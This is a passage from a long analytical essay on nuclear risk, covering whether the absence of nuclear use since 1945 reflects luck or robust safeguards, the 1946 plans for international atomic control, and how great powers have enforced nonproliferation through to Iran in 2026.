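These admissions are striking because officials usually like to credit their own skill. But the officials do not all mean the same thing by luck. Dean Acheson, a former secretary of state who advised Kennedy in 1962, also put the outcome down to "plain dumb luck". He had wanted to bomb the missile sites, and he meant that Kennedy's milder policy had worked only because Khrushchev handled the crisis badly. McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, thought the risk of nuclear war had been small, though still much too large for comfort. A participant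 who learns of a hidden danger decades later can judge no better than a historian how likely it was to cause a war.

### What many harmless incidents show

*Too Close for Comfort* (Lewis, Williams and colleagues, 2014) lists thirteen incidents of near nuclear use between 1962 and 2002. The causes include a training tape that operators mistook for a real attack, a faulty computer chip and a research rocket. Bennett counts thirteen close calls of accidental or unauthorized use, and another twelve episodes in which leaders considered deliberate use. None of these cases led to the use of a nuclear weapon, which might mean that the world was lucky many times, or that there were more safeguards than the stories suggest.

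Both inferences apply the formula for surviving a run of years to a run of incidents. Let *q* be the chance that an incident leads to nuclear use, and suppose for simplicity that it is the same every time and that the incidents are independent. The chance that *n* incidents all end harmlessly is then (1 − *q*)^*n*. For thirteen incidents it gives these results:

| Chance of nuclear use per incident | Chance that all thirteen end harmlessly |
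|---|---|
| 1% | 88% |
| 5% | 51% |
| 10% | 25% |
| 30% | 1% |
| 50% | 0.01% |

The argument for luck takes *q*, the chance that an incident ends in nuclear use, as known. If a historian concludes that *q* was 10% for each of the thirteen incidents, then the chance that none would end in nuclear use was only one in four, and the world was fairly lucky.

The argument for hidden safeguards rests on estimating *q*, which is unknown, from the run of harmless incidents. If every value of *q* seemed equally likely at the start, the average estimate after *n* harmless incidents is 1/(*n* + 2), which is 50% before any incidents, about 7% after thirteen and about 2% after fifty. Each harmless incident is therefore some evidence that the next one will also end well.

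This second argument is a serious problem for the most dramatic accounts. If all thirteen incidents had been coin tosses, the odds of avoiding nuclear use every time would have been about 1 in 8,000, and it is much easier to believe that the incidents were less dangerous than they looked. But the record is weak evidence for a 1% risk per incident over a 5% risk, since thirteen incidents without nuclear use are only about 1.7 times as likely at the lower figure. At 5%, the chance of at least one nuclear use was almost half. So most incidents may have been well contained, and the overall outcome could still have been quite lucky.

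Counting more harmless incidents does not settle the matter either, because the estimated yearly risk stays about the same. If *n* harmless incidents occurred over *T* years, there were *n*/*T* per year, and the estimated chance that any one of them would lead to catastrophe is roughly 1/*n*. Multiplying the two gives a yearly risk of about 1/*T*, whatever *n* is. Finding twenty more harmless incidents would make incidents look more frequent but individually less dangerous.

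Lewis and colleagues conclude from their cases that inadvertent use is more likely than was widely believed. To support that, they need to show how close the incidents came to nuclear use, not just how many there were. Bennett suggests that a fuller list could help establish a lower bound on nuclear risk, since many close calls remain secret. The known cases give a minimum number of close calls, but setting a minimum for the risk also requires judging how dangerous each one was.

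The formula has other limits. Incidents during the same crisis are not independent, and a false alarm is more dangerous when leaders already expect an attack. The observation selection effect may also distort the count.

### Telling luck from robustness

Aviation researchers face a similar problem, because mid-air collisions are rare but near collisions are more common. *Application of Bayesian Networks and Information Theory* uses reports of aircraft that came too close together to model which barriers failed and how well the others might work. The same approach could help with nuclear incidents. If a false alarm got past only one of five independent checks, the system was probably sound, but if it got past four, the outcome depended heavily on the fifth.

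The checks have to be independent, as a satellite and a ground radar are. Two screens fed by the same faulty computer provide only one check. Historians therefore need to know how many people looked at the information, what each of them saw, and where it came from.

Individual judgement is harder to classify. Lewis and colleagues write that individual decisions, often in disobedience of protocol, "saved the day" on several occasions. The best-known examples are Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who reported a missile warning as false in 1983, and Vasily Arkhipov, who is said to have opposed firing a nuclear torpedo from the submarine B-59 in 1962. Pelopidas's definition would count a rescue by disobedience as luck. A defender of the system could reply that armed forces put people in the chain of command to use their judgement. Which view fits depends on what other officers in the same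 post would have done. If nearly all of them would have held back, human caution was a dependable safeguard even though no rule required it, but if half would have followed the procedure and passed on the warning or fired, the world was lucky in who was on duty.

*Facing Nuclear War* (Lebow et al., 2023) uses counterfactual analysis, changing one detail of a crisis and working out what would probably have followed. It finds that the risk of unintended escalation was higher than people generally assume. The method is well suited to a question about missing safeguards, but its answers depend on judgements about how people would have acted in a situation they never faced.

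The repairs made after an incident are easier to check. After the Thule crash, the United States stopped keeping nuclear-armed bombers in the air on routine alert, which removed that source of accidents. But it had continued the flights after a similar bomber scattered hydrogen bombs over Spain two years earlier. The American air defence command had a false alarm caused by a training tape in November 1979 and another caused by a faulty chip only seven months later. After the Cuban crisis, Washington and Moscow set up a direct communications link, although Lewis and colleagues think people overestimate how well leaders can communicate through it in an emergency.

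The old incidents overstate the present danger if engineers and commanders fixed each fault properly, but a similar failure could happen elsewhere if they fixed only the broken part. New conditions can also make old repairs less useful. For example, a hotline between two capitals does little in a crisis that involves three. Wheeler and Williams argue in *Surviving the Unmanageable* that more nuclear rivals, more kinds of military competition and unstable technology have made crisis management increasingly fragile.

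## The case for a world nuclear authority, from 1946 to now

Better warning systems and cautious officers can make nuclear war less likely in any given year. Advocates of a world authority think this is not enough, because some risk remains as long as rival states own the weapons. Early advocates reached this view within weeks of Hiroshima, before there were any near misses to study, by reasoning from how great powers had always behaved.

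### Forecasts that rivalry must end in war

In September 1945 the physicist Albert Einstein told an interviewer that only a world government could save civilization, according to Peace and Health Blog's *Albert Einstein and the Problem of War* (2025). He gave his reasons that autumn in an article, *Control of Atomic Bomb*. The bomb had made war more destructive, he argued, but its cause was still the existence of powerful sovereign states. He wrote that another war was "sure to come", though he did not try to say when.

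Einstein wanted the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain to hand over all their armed forces to a world government. He proposed that the Soviets write the first draft of its constitution, to reduce their suspicion. The new government could intervene in any country where a minority was oppressing the majority. Einstein opposed a gradual approach because he thought the Soviets would see only that the Americans were keeping the secret of the bomb.

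Many of the scientists who built the bomb campaigned for something narrower, the "international control of atomic energy". Teaching Social Studies' *Einstein's Postwar Campaign to Save the World from Nuclear Destruction* describes Einstein's central role in their movement. The British philosopher Bertrand Russell at one stage wanted America to threaten the Soviet Union with war. In 1951 he wrote that, barring something unforeseeable, the century would end in one of three ways: human extinction, a return to barbarism after a catastrophic loss of population, or a single world government with a monopoly of the major weapons.

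None of these happened. In the Cato Institute's *Nuclear Weapons Don't Matter*, Mueller lists Russell's forecast with several others. The strategist Herman Kahn strongly doubted that humanity could get through several decades of an unchecked arms race. Hans Morgenthau, an international relations theorist, wrote in 1979 that a strategic nuclear war was approaching "ineluctably". Mueller concludes that either we are the luckiest people in history or the forecasters overstated the risks.

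C. P. Snow's 1960 forecast was more careful than Schelling's summary suggests. In *The Moral Un-Neutrality of Science*, Snow said governments could either restrict nuclear arms, starting with a test ban, or let the arms race accelerate and spread. If they let it spread, he predicted, China and several other states would have bombs within six years, and within ten "some of those bombs are going off". He gave accident, folly and madness as possible causes, and did not say that a general war would follow.

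Snow's defenders can point out that in 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to ban nuclear tests everywhere except underground, but this only partly saves his forecast. Snow reasoned statistically that if enough states make enough weapons, some will explode. The test ban did not stop the superpowers from building tens of thousands more, and China tested its first bomb when he had predicted. By his reasoning the danger should have been extreme, yet no weapon has exploded by accident with a nuclear yield.

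Einstein's forecast is harder to refute because it has no date, and any constant risk makes the event almost certain over a long enough period. At a constant risk of 1% a year, the chance of getting through eighty-one years is about 44%, so the record since 1945 is compatible with that risk. The chance of getting through a thousand years is about 1 in 23,000.

The risk need not stay constant, however. Suppose it starts at 1% a year and falls by 2% of its value each year. The yearly risks then add up to only 0.5 over all future time, and the chance that the event never happens is about 61%. So the inevitability argument must also assume that rival states cannot keep reducing the risk. The deep cuts of the 1990s are evidence against that assumption, though the lapse of New START supports it.

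### Why inspectors would not be enough

In January 1946 the American secretary of state, James Byrnes, asked a committee under Dean Acheson to work out how international control might operate. The committee passed the work to five consultants. David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power company, chaired them, and J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the Los Alamos laboratory, was their leading physicist. Their plan became known as the Acheson–Lilienthal Report.

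In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) unanimously rejected the obvious scheme they had started from, a treaty outlawing atomic weapons with inspectors to catch cheats. Their basic objection was that making a bomb and producing nuclear power involve mostly the same steps, so an inspector who found a uranium mine or a reactor would have to work out what its owner meant to do with the product.

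Inspection would also be an enormous job. The consultants cited an estimate that a single plant that separates uranium by diffusion would need 300 inspectors. They would have to check on people as well as instruments, and keep track of where scientists worked. Few talented engineers would want a career in policing and auditing, and inspectors who did no research of their own would not recognize a factory based on a new principle. Finally, a government that suspected its neighbour of cheating would have a strong reason to start a secret programme too.

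### The Atomic Development Authority

Barnard and colleagues proposed taking all dangerous nuclear work away from states. A United Nations agency, the Atomic Development Authority, would own the world's uranium and thorium or control them under lease. It would run the mines, the uranium enrichment plants and the reactors that made plutonium, and it alone would do research on atomic explosives. States and companies could still use radioactive tracers, small research reactors and some power reactors under licence.

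Ownership would make cheating much easier to recognize. If a country has fifty lawful uranium mines and secretly diverts ore from one, an inspector learns almost nothing from finding a mine. But when the only lawful mines belong to the Authority, a mine that anyone else opens is a violation whatever its purpose, which Barnard and colleagues called a "red light". The Authority could also choose designs that were easy to audit, and its geologists and engineers would learn what was happening in a country by working there. If it suspected a site it had no right to enter, it might ask an international court for access.

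To guard against seizure, the consultants proposed spreading the Authority's mines, plants and stockpiles among nations so that no country had a dominant share. They did not expect the Authority to defend its plants, because a United Nations guard could be little more than a token against the host country's army. But a government that seized the plants on its territory would reveal its intentions at once, and its rivals could respond using similar plants on their own soil.

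The Authority would have been much less than a full central authority. It could have detected a great power's attempt to build a bomb, and probably slowed it down, but it could not have stopped it. Safety would still have depended ultimately on threats from other states, as it does under deterrence, though those states would have had far more warning than a missile gives.

Two of the plan's technical assumptions later failed. One was that engineers could "denature" bomb material by adding something that left it useful as reactor fuel but useless in a weapon. The consultants admitted that a skilled state could reverse the process but thought this would take a major effort. The Department of State's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946) records that within two weeks of publication General Leslie Groves, the head of the wartime bomb project, had gathered its scientists to reconsider the idea.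 Diluting uranium-235 with enough ordinary uranium does make it useless for bombs until someone enriches it again, but there is no comparable way to denature plutonium.

The other assumption was that good uranium ore was rare. By the 1950s, prospectors had found so much of it that controlling the mines was no longer workable, according to *The Race to Nonproliferation*, an article from the Los Alamos laboratory (Summerscales, 2026).

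### Baruch's version and the Soviet reply

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom conservatives in Congress trusted, to present the American plan to the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for someone else's report and made several changes to it before he presented the plan in June 1946.

Baruch's most famous change concerned punishment, which the consultants had largely left open. In the speech known as *The Baruch Plan*, he called for "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" of violators and proposed that the five permanent members of the Security Council lose their veto over such cases. *Evatt to Chifley and Makin*, a cable from the Australian foreign minister to his government, quotes Baruch: "There must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements". According to Time's *Faces to the Sun*, delegates received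 the speech warmly but privately called the veto clause "unrealistic".

Baruch also wanted private companies to do most of the mining and refining. He put a survey of Soviet uranium near the start of the process and the disposal of American bombs near the end. The Acheson–Lilienthal Report had also let the United States keep making bombs for a time, but the early survey favored the Americans further, because they could learn where the Soviet mines were and then withdraw, having given up very little.

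Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order in *Draft international convention to prohibit the production and employment of weapons* (1946), with a ban on atomic weapons first and controls later. A press report of the time, *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*, gives his deadlines as three months to destroy existing bombs and six months for each country to pass laws against violations.

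| | Acheson–Lilienthal | Baruch | Gromyko |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium mining | By the Authority | Mostly by private firms, under the Authority's supervision | By states |
| Punishment of violators | Left largely open | By the United Nations, without a veto | By each state under its own laws |
| American bombs | Given up at an unspecified stage | Given up once controls were working | Destroyed within three months |

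The Dutch delegate, Eelco van Kleffens, replied that bans alone had a poor record. According to another press report, *Soviet's Proposal*, he said that thirty countries had signed the 1925 protocol against gas and germ warfare, yet the major states kept researching these weapons and held great stocks of them during the Second World War. This was a fair objection to relying on a ban to remove weapons. But the same states largely refrained from using gas against one another in that war, with no authority to stop them, so the example also gives some support to people who trust deterrence and norms.

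On 30 December 1946 the commission approved the main principles of the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Columbia Journalism School's *1946*, which reproduces a news report from the time, says that Gromyko asked again that morning for an early ban, but that the majority would accept one only as part of a full control treaty. The vote did not create an authority, because a treaty needed Soviet agreement. Talks continued until the commission dissolved.

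### Who was to blame

The simplest explanation is that Joseph Stalin wanted a bomb. Gromyko said forty years later that Stalin would never have given up building one. He also said that Truman would not have given up the American bomb, which he had an interest in saying, but his account of Stalin fits the evidence. The University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, a collection of Soviet documents, shows that Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, followed the talks closely but did not necessarily believe that agreement was possible or even desirable.

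Others put more of the blame on Washington. In *Atomic War or Peace*, Einstein (1947) wrote that the Americans had made their offer conditional on terms that Moscow was determined to refuse. Henry Wallace, Truman's secretary of commerce, compared the talks to a card game in which the Soviet Union had only two cards: American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium. Baruch, he said, wanted to see both before deciding whether to play on. Oppenheimer thought Soviet refusal was an essential part of why the talks failed, as Summerscales reports, but he also called Baruch's plan "a negotiating position, not a basis for agreement". He criticized American leaders for preaching openness while guarding their secrets and for never negotiating directly with Moscow at the highest level.

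The veto receives more attention than it deserves. Acheson, Wallace and the columnist Walter Lippmann all thought it hardly mattered. If a great power broke the treaty, the others would decide whether to go to war regardless of any voting rule. Baruch made compromise harder for himself by insisting on the point in public.

### Was agreement ever possible?

The fullest attempt to answer this is *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021), by the historian Waqar Zaidi and the political scientist Allan Dafoe. They call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that it had several causes and removing one would probably not have changed the result. They doubt that clearer thinking or better diplomacy would have been enough.

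Zaidi and Dafoe identify two obstacles that even sincere negotiators would have faced. One was the order of the steps. Any plan that moved in stages would favour one side at some point, and the two governments disagreed about how much each stage was worth. The other was a conflict between transparency and security. The Americans needed to see enough of the Soviet Union to be sure that it had no secret bomb programme, but the Soviet government could safely show only so much, because a list of its mines and laboratories would also be a list of targets. A bargain was possible only if Moscow could safely reveal enough to satisfy Washington, and Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine any scheme that met this condition in 1946.

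Openness would have been risky for the Americans too. They had fewer than twenty bombs in 1947, and negotiations might have revealed how few. Many American officials also felt little urgency because they expected to keep their monopoly for years. Groves compared Soviet industry to an oxcart and American industry to an automobile, and the Soviet test of 1949 took most military planners by surprise.

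Zaidi and Dafoe can imagine international control succeeding only in a very different world. Moscow might have accepted a junior role, perhaps if Stalin had died in 1945, or the two powers might have had fewer conflicts in Europe and Asia. They might have been equal in both conventional and nuclear forces, which would have made a symmetrical bargain easier to reach. Their leaders might have cared far more about the distant future. Or the United States might have stopped the Soviet nuclear programme by force.

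The study bases its conclusion on a single episode and acknowledges that historians know much less about Soviet decisions than American ones. Its conclusion is still persuasive about 1946, when one side had the bomb and the other was determined to get it. The study also gives advocates of a world authority some encouragement, because it shows that the only government with the bomb officially proposed to give it up, even if several of the officials involved were half-hearted or cynical.

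According to Summerscales, satellites, seismic sensors and air sampling now make it possible to monitor a country's nuclear activities from a distance, which eases one obstacle to a world authority, the conflict between transparency and security. The IAEA, founded in 1957, already does a small part of what the consultants wanted, but it does not own the nuclear industry.

The amount of bomb material that now exists would make a world authority's job harder. If a state had produced 100 tonnes of plutonium, a 1% error in its accounts would amount to a tonne, enough for 125 bombs at eight kilograms each. A new authority would face that uncertainty in several countries at once, whereas in 1946 only one country had any bombs to declare.

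### Deudney's modern argument

The American political scientist Daniel Deudney revived the case against relying on sovereign states in *Bounding Power* (2007). He starts from an old puzzle in the work of the seventeenth-century English philosopher Thomas Hobbes. Hobbes thought people needed a government because without one even the strongest man could be killed by the weakest, for example in his sleep. But he did not think states needed a government above them, because a state is much harder to destroy than a person.

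Deudney argues that nuclear weapons have removed this difference. No army, however large, can reliably stop a nuclear-armed enemy from destroying a state's cities within an hour. States have become as vulnerable as Hobbes's sleeping man, so the reasoning that led individuals to accept government now applies to states as well.

Waltz accepts the same facts about vulnerability but concludes that a state that can retaliate is secure, because nobody will attack it. Deudney argues that such a state depends on its enemy's restraint and the reliability of its enemy's machines, and can no longer protect its people if either fails. They disagree about how often deterrence fails, which is why the near misses matter so much to both sides.

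Deudney prefers what he calls republican arrangements, in which states restrain one another by mutual agreement, to a world state. He thinks people have to fear both violence between powers that no government controls and violence by a government too strong to resist, and that a government with a monopoly of nuclear weapons would be an extreme case of the second. His historical model is the early United States, whose member states joined together partly to avoid fighting each other but kept their own militias so that the new government could not dominate them.

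In nuclear policy this means deep arms control. States would keep few weapons, make them slow to use, and divide control over them among several people, so that neither a rival government nor one reckless leader could start a war quickly. Deudney is troubled by how much power the bomb gives one person, usually a president, even in a democracy.

His proposal is closer to decentralized management than to the Baruch Plan, because it has no enforcer at the top. Like other agreements between rivals, it therefore depends on their continued consent. The United States and Russia practised a modest version of mutual restraint for decades, then let the inspections stop and the limits expire. Supporters of a stronger body doubt that restraint by consent can last. They include the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who extends the argument to technologies not yet invented.

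### Tyranny, or a prize worth fighting for

An authority that could disarm Russia or the United States against its will would have to be stronger than either. If the wrong people took control of it, nobody outside could restrain them. People have overthrown many tyrannies with help from a rival state or from exiles who found refuge in one, and under a world government there would be no rival state. Control of the authority would also be so valuable that states or factions might fight a war over it.

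Soviet officials raised a version of this objection at the time. The physicist Dmitri Skobeltsyn, who advised their delegation, predicted that any controlling organization would probably be American in practice. This fear was reasonable, given how many votes the United States and its allies had in the United Nations in 1946.

Einstein admitted that he feared the tyranny of a world government, but he feared another war more. He added that if states did not create such a government by agreement, the winner of a future war would impose a more dangerous one on everyone else. Two years later, in a passage reproduced in The Dish's *Einstein Writes* (2008), he accepted that forbidding members to leave would risk civil war. He still thought world government was certain to come and that the question was how much would be lost in reaching it.

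Einstein's comparison of world tyranny with war is weaker than it first appears. In 1945 he thought an atomic war might kill two-thirds of humanity but would leave enough books and capable people to restore civilization. A world tyranny might never end, so it could do more harm in the long run than a war from which civilization recovered. A small chance of tyranny might then outweigh a larger chance of war. Einstein's argument is much stronger if a nuclear war could cause extinction or permanent collapse.

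George Orwell's 1947 essay for the series *Future of Socialism* suggests that a world of armed rivals offers no protection against tyranny. He wrote that the worst outcome might be a world in which everyone was too afraid to use the bomb. Two or three vast states, unable to conquer one another and safe from revolt at home, could then keep their people in something like slavery. This has not happened so far. The Soviet Union still had tens of thousands of warheads in 1991, when its rulers lost power and the country broke up.

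A more practical reply is to limit what the authority can do. The Acheson–Lilienthal report proposed an authority with no army and no power over ordinary politics, and would have left as much research and industry as possible in national hands. Spreading the authority's plants across countries would have protected states from the authority as well as from one another. But a body this weak could not coerce a great power, so the plan avoided tyranny by giving up guaranteed enforcement. Baruch tried to restore enforcement by removing the veto, although the force would still have come from national armies.

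Even a successful authority could not erase the knowledge of how to make a bomb. In *A World Without Nuclear Weapons?* (2009), Schelling warned that a dozen disarmed states might keep plans to rebuild their arsenals at short notice, and that any serious crisis would then start a race in which the first to finish could threaten the rest. Lilienthal's group had hoped to make that race slow and visible. A government that saw a rival reopening a plant would have weeks or months to respond, rather than the minutes available to a government that launches on warning.

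## The case that a few great powers ran the system

Nobody set up the authority that Lilienthal's group designed, but from the 1960s the American and Soviet governments did part of its work. They pressed other states to give up the bomb, using aid, threats and occasionally force. If they are the main reason so few states have it, the period since 1945 is weaker evidence for decentralized management than it looks, because most governments never had to cope with a nuclear-armed neighbour.

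The historian Francis Gavin calls the American part of this effort "inhibition". *Strategies of Inhibition* (Gavin 2015) argues that the United States has worked since the start of the nuclear age to slow, halt and reverse the spread of the bomb, and to limit the damage where it failed. Gavin treats this as an aim in its own right, separate from containing communism or opening up the world economy, and finds that Washington pursued it against friends as well as enemies. The motive was self-interest. If Waltz is right that even a small arsenal deters a great power, a great power that wants to keep its freedom of action has a strong reason to stop small states from getting one.

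In *The Hegemon's Tool Kit*, the political scientist Rebecca Davis Gibbons (2022) extends the argument to the NPT by studying how the United States got other countries to join the treaty and stay in it. *Roundtable Review 15-35* (Craig, Amadae and colleagues, 2024), a discussion of the book, summarizes her cases. In 1995, for example, American diplomats wanted members to extend the treaty indefinitely, and Indonesia wanted a commitment to a full ban on nuclear tests in return. The Americans split the non-aligned states by persuading South Africa not to back Indonesia, and members extended the treaty without any legally binding concession by the nuclear powers.

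### The tools

Security guarantees helped bring allies into the NPT. Japan signed it in 1970 but ratified it only in 1976, after the Ford administration repeated its promise to defend the country against nuclear or conventional attack. A protector can also pressure its ally by threatening to withdraw such a promise. The historian Hal Brands asks in *Article Review Forum 68* (Maddux and Macdonald, 2017) how much of the effect in West Germany and South Korea came from the promise and how much from the American troops stationed there.

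Export controls limit a state's means of building a bomb. India made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes, using American heavy water. Eliza Gheorghe, who studies the nuclear trade, describes a market that emerged in the 1950s in which suppliers competed intensely and had reason to sell technology that made a bomb easier to build. After the Indian test, Henry Kissinger, the American secretary of state, brought the main suppliers together to agree on limits. The group they formed, the Nuclear Suppliers Group, now has 48 members. It needed Soviet cooperation from the start, since any large exporter outside the group could have made the sales that members refused.

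Governments that expect sanctions to hurt them badly may never start a nuclear weapons programme, and the ones that go ahead are those that think they can withstand them. Sanctions have a poor reputation because North Korea built the bomb despite them, but counting only the states that Washington punished makes the policy look less effective than it was. Bell et al. (2023) include the deterrent effect of sanctions in a long list of American successes, along with pressure on West Germany, Sweden, South Korea and Taiwan to abandon their programmes.

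### Why two rivals would cooperate

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on very little in the 1960s, yet their delegations drafted most of the NPT together in private and then presented it to the other negotiators in Geneva. People often describe the treaty either as a bargain most states wanted or as a cartel run by those that already had the bomb. To explain the superpowers' cooperation, Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015) that neither a bargain nor a cartel would have worked alone.

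Suppose, to use invented numbers, that thirty states could build a bomb. Twenty-five of them would prefer that none did, but each would build one if a neighbour did. The other five want the bomb whatever anyone else does. A voluntary bargain fails because the five break it and their neighbours follow. A pure cartel, in which the superpowers coerce all thirty, also fails because coercing that many states is too great a burden. But if the superpowers coerce only the five, the other twenty-five can safely keep their word.

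Each superpower also needs the other to take part. If Washington alone cut off a disobedient ally, Moscow could offer that ally protection and reactors and draw it away from the United States. Coe and Vaynman found support for this theory in data on how the superpowers reacted when states failed to join or obey the treaty. A well-known episode from August 1977 fits the theory closely. Soviet officials told the Americans that a satellite had spotted what looked like a nuclear test site in South Africa's Kalahari desert. The Americans confirmed it, several governments put pressure on Pretoria, and the test did not take place. South Africa still built six bombs in secret, and later dismantled them.

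Coe and Vaynman think the superpowers began to collude because their own allies became harder to manage once they had the bomb, as France did for Washington and China for Moscow. The historian Leopoldo Nuti, who also reviewed their work for *Article Review Forum 68*, is unconvinced, because in the 1950s the United States was sharing nuclear weapons with its NATO allies. This was tolerable while Soviet forces could barely reach American cities. Once they could, a war begun by an ally might destroy the United States, so Washington wanted fewer allies to have control over nuclear weapons. He adds that Moscow's main worry was always West Germany. If Nuti is right, the joint enforcement was itself a product of deterrence between two equals, and a different balance of power might not produce it again.

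### South Korea and Taiwan

South Korea and Taiwan are the best evidence for the view that a few great powers ran the system, because both wanted the bomb, had capable engineers, and tried more than once to get it.

In 1971 President Nixon withdrew one of the two American divisions in South Korea. President Park Chung-hee, who feared that the other would follow, started a secret weapons programme and negotiated to buy a French reprocessing plant, which separates plutonium from used reactor fuel. The United States got South Korea to ratify the NPT in April 1975 by threatening to cancel economic and nuclear contracts. It then pressed South Korea not to buy the French plant, warning that the whole relationship was at stake, including American protection. Park gave up the purchase in early 1976.

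Park's interest revived when President Carter announced in 1977 that he would withdraw the remaining American ground troops. Carter shelved that plan in 1979, and an assassin killed Park the same year. The general who took power next, Chun Doo-hwan, needed American recognition and closed what was left of the programme. Even then, American control was incomplete. In 2004 South Korea admitted that its scientists had separated a little plutonium in 1982 and enriched a tiny amount of uranium in 2000 without telling the IAEA.

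Taiwan's programme began after China's first test in 1964. Taiwan bought a Canadian research reactor of the same general type that India used for its bomb. In 1976 IAEA inspectors found discrepancies in Taiwan's plutonium accounts while its government was trying to buy reprocessing technology. The American ambassador threatened to end nuclear, military and economic assistance, and Taiwan stopped. Three years later the United States moved its embassy to Beijing and gave notice that it would end its defence treaty with Taiwan. Taiwan secretly resumed work in the 1980s. In January 1988 Chang Hsien-yi, the deputy head of Taiwan's nuclear research institute and a CIA informant, left for the United States. American officials used his information to make Taiwan shut the reactor and dismantle the rest of the programme.

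It seems unlikely that either government would have stopped without this pressure, but the pressure worked under unusual conditions. Both countries depended on one protector, the United States, for weapons, trade and reactor fuel, and the Soviet Union did not offer to replace it. The United States also had a highly placed spy in Taiwan. American decisions had helped create the demand for nuclear weapons in both countries, since the nuclear work started or resumed when the United States seemed to be withdrawing its protection.

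### Bombing nuclear programmes

Threats of this kind do not work on a government that has no protector to lose, and several times an enemy has bombed such a government's nuclear facilities instead. In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built research reactor near Baghdad that was close to starting up. Many people have since credited the raid with keeping Saddam Hussein from getting nuclear weapons.

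Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, a Norwegian political scientist, reached a different conclusion in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), using newly available Iraqi sources. She found that before the attack Iraq had been drifting towards the option of a bomb without a firm decision to build one. Osirak was poorly suited to making plutonium for weapons, and both IAEA inspectors and French engineers were watching it. After the raid, Saddam ordered a secret weapons programme with far more money and staff. The programme was badly run and took a slower technical route, enriching uranium at sites unknown to inspectors, but ten years later Iraq was on the threshold of a bomb. Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War and the inspections that followed ended the effort. The inspectors had the right to search the country and destroy what they found.

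Syria offers better evidence that bombing can work. In September 2007 Israel destroyed a building in the eastern desert that the IAEA later judged was very likely a reactor. American intelligence officials said that North Korea had helped to build it. Syria did not retaliate, and no evidence has emerged that it restarted the project before civil war broke out in 2011. The project seems to have depended on a single building and on foreign help, so Syria had little left to rebuild with. Iraq, by contrast, had thousands of trained people and a leader who could spend oil money on them.

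Neither raid fits neatly with the claim that a few great powers ran the system. Israel, a small nuclear-armed state outside the NPT, carried out both. In 1981 the United States joined the rest of the Security Council in condemning the attack, and in 2007 President Bush turned down an Israeli request that American aircraft bomb the site instead.

### Iran since June 2025

Iran is a much harder target than Syria, and it was already under inspection. In 2015 it accepted limits on enrichment in an agreement with the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France and Germany. Trump left the agreement in 2018, and Iran then exceeded the limits. By June 2025 it had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%. Enriching that to weapons grade would take little further work and, by the IAEA's usual measure, would produce enough for about ten bombs.

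On 13 June 2025 Israel began a twelve-day bombing campaign against Iran, which the United States joined. Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, reports that the strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants then known to be working. Iran had declared another plant, at Isfahan, on 12 June. Inspectors were due to visit it the day the bombing began, but they have never seen it. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the IAEA does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material.

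A second war began on 28 February 2026, and attackers again hit nuclear facilities, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. By June, the United States and Iran were negotiating under a ceasefire that i24NEWS's *US and Iran zero in on four nuclear issues* (2026) described as tenuous. Webindia123's *Iran-US negotiations stalled over uranium enrichment dispute, mediators warn of renewed conflict* (2026) reported on 21 November that the talks had stalled over what to do with the enriched uranium.

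Nobody outside Iran can say where that uranium is. At the IAEA board meeting on 19 November 2026, the United States, Britain, France and Germany complained that the agency had "lost continuity of knowledge" about it for a year and a half. Inspectors maintain that continuity with seals, cameras and repeated measurements. After a long gap they would have to reconstruct what happened to each container, and even after a new count they might not know whether some material had gone elsewhere. Iran has kept them away from all the sites bombed in June 2025. In the latest quarter they inspected only the Bushehr power station, which runs on low-enriched Russian fuel.

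Iran says it cannot discuss monitoring while Trump is threatening to bomb the same facilities again. Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026) reports that Iran also promised to resume full safeguards once conditions allow, and objected to an American reward of up to $20 million for information about its programme. Iran has an obvious interest in delay, but a government that tells inspectors where its uranium is may also be helping an attacker find it. Zaidi and Dafoe found the same conflict between transparency and security in the talks of 1946.

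Some Iranian politicians want to leave the NPT, which requires three months' notice. In September one member of parliament submitted an urgent proposal to withdraw, arguing that after two attacks membership brought only harm. Vetogate's Arabic report *Iranian parliamentary proposal to withdraw from the NPT* (2026) also quotes a colleague on the national security committee, who said that Iran would not withdraw, on instructions from higher officials. He thought a state should leave only once it had a weapon, because even debating the subject in parliament could bring further harm. In mid-November, Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026) described an intense debate in society and among the powerful. Two days later another senior member called withdrawal "a serious national demand", according to Iranian state broadcaster Press TV's *NPT withdrawal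 a 'serious national demand' in Iran* (2026).

It is too early to say whether Iran will follow Iraq's path after 1981. The strikes set back its ability to enrich uranium, perhaps by years, but they also ended the inspections through which the rest of the world knew how much uranium it had. Six powers, including Russia and China, had acted together to set the 2015 limits, whereas two nuclear-armed states carried out the attacks of 2025 and 2026 without the others.

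### Nobody policed the enforcers

Critics of this reading reply that the great powers used the system mainly to restrain other countries. No one could make the NPT's five nuclear powers keep their promise to disarm. The world's arsenals peaked sixteen years after the treaty came into force, and nearly all the weapons were American or Soviet. The United States and Russia still own about 86% of the world's nuclear weapons.

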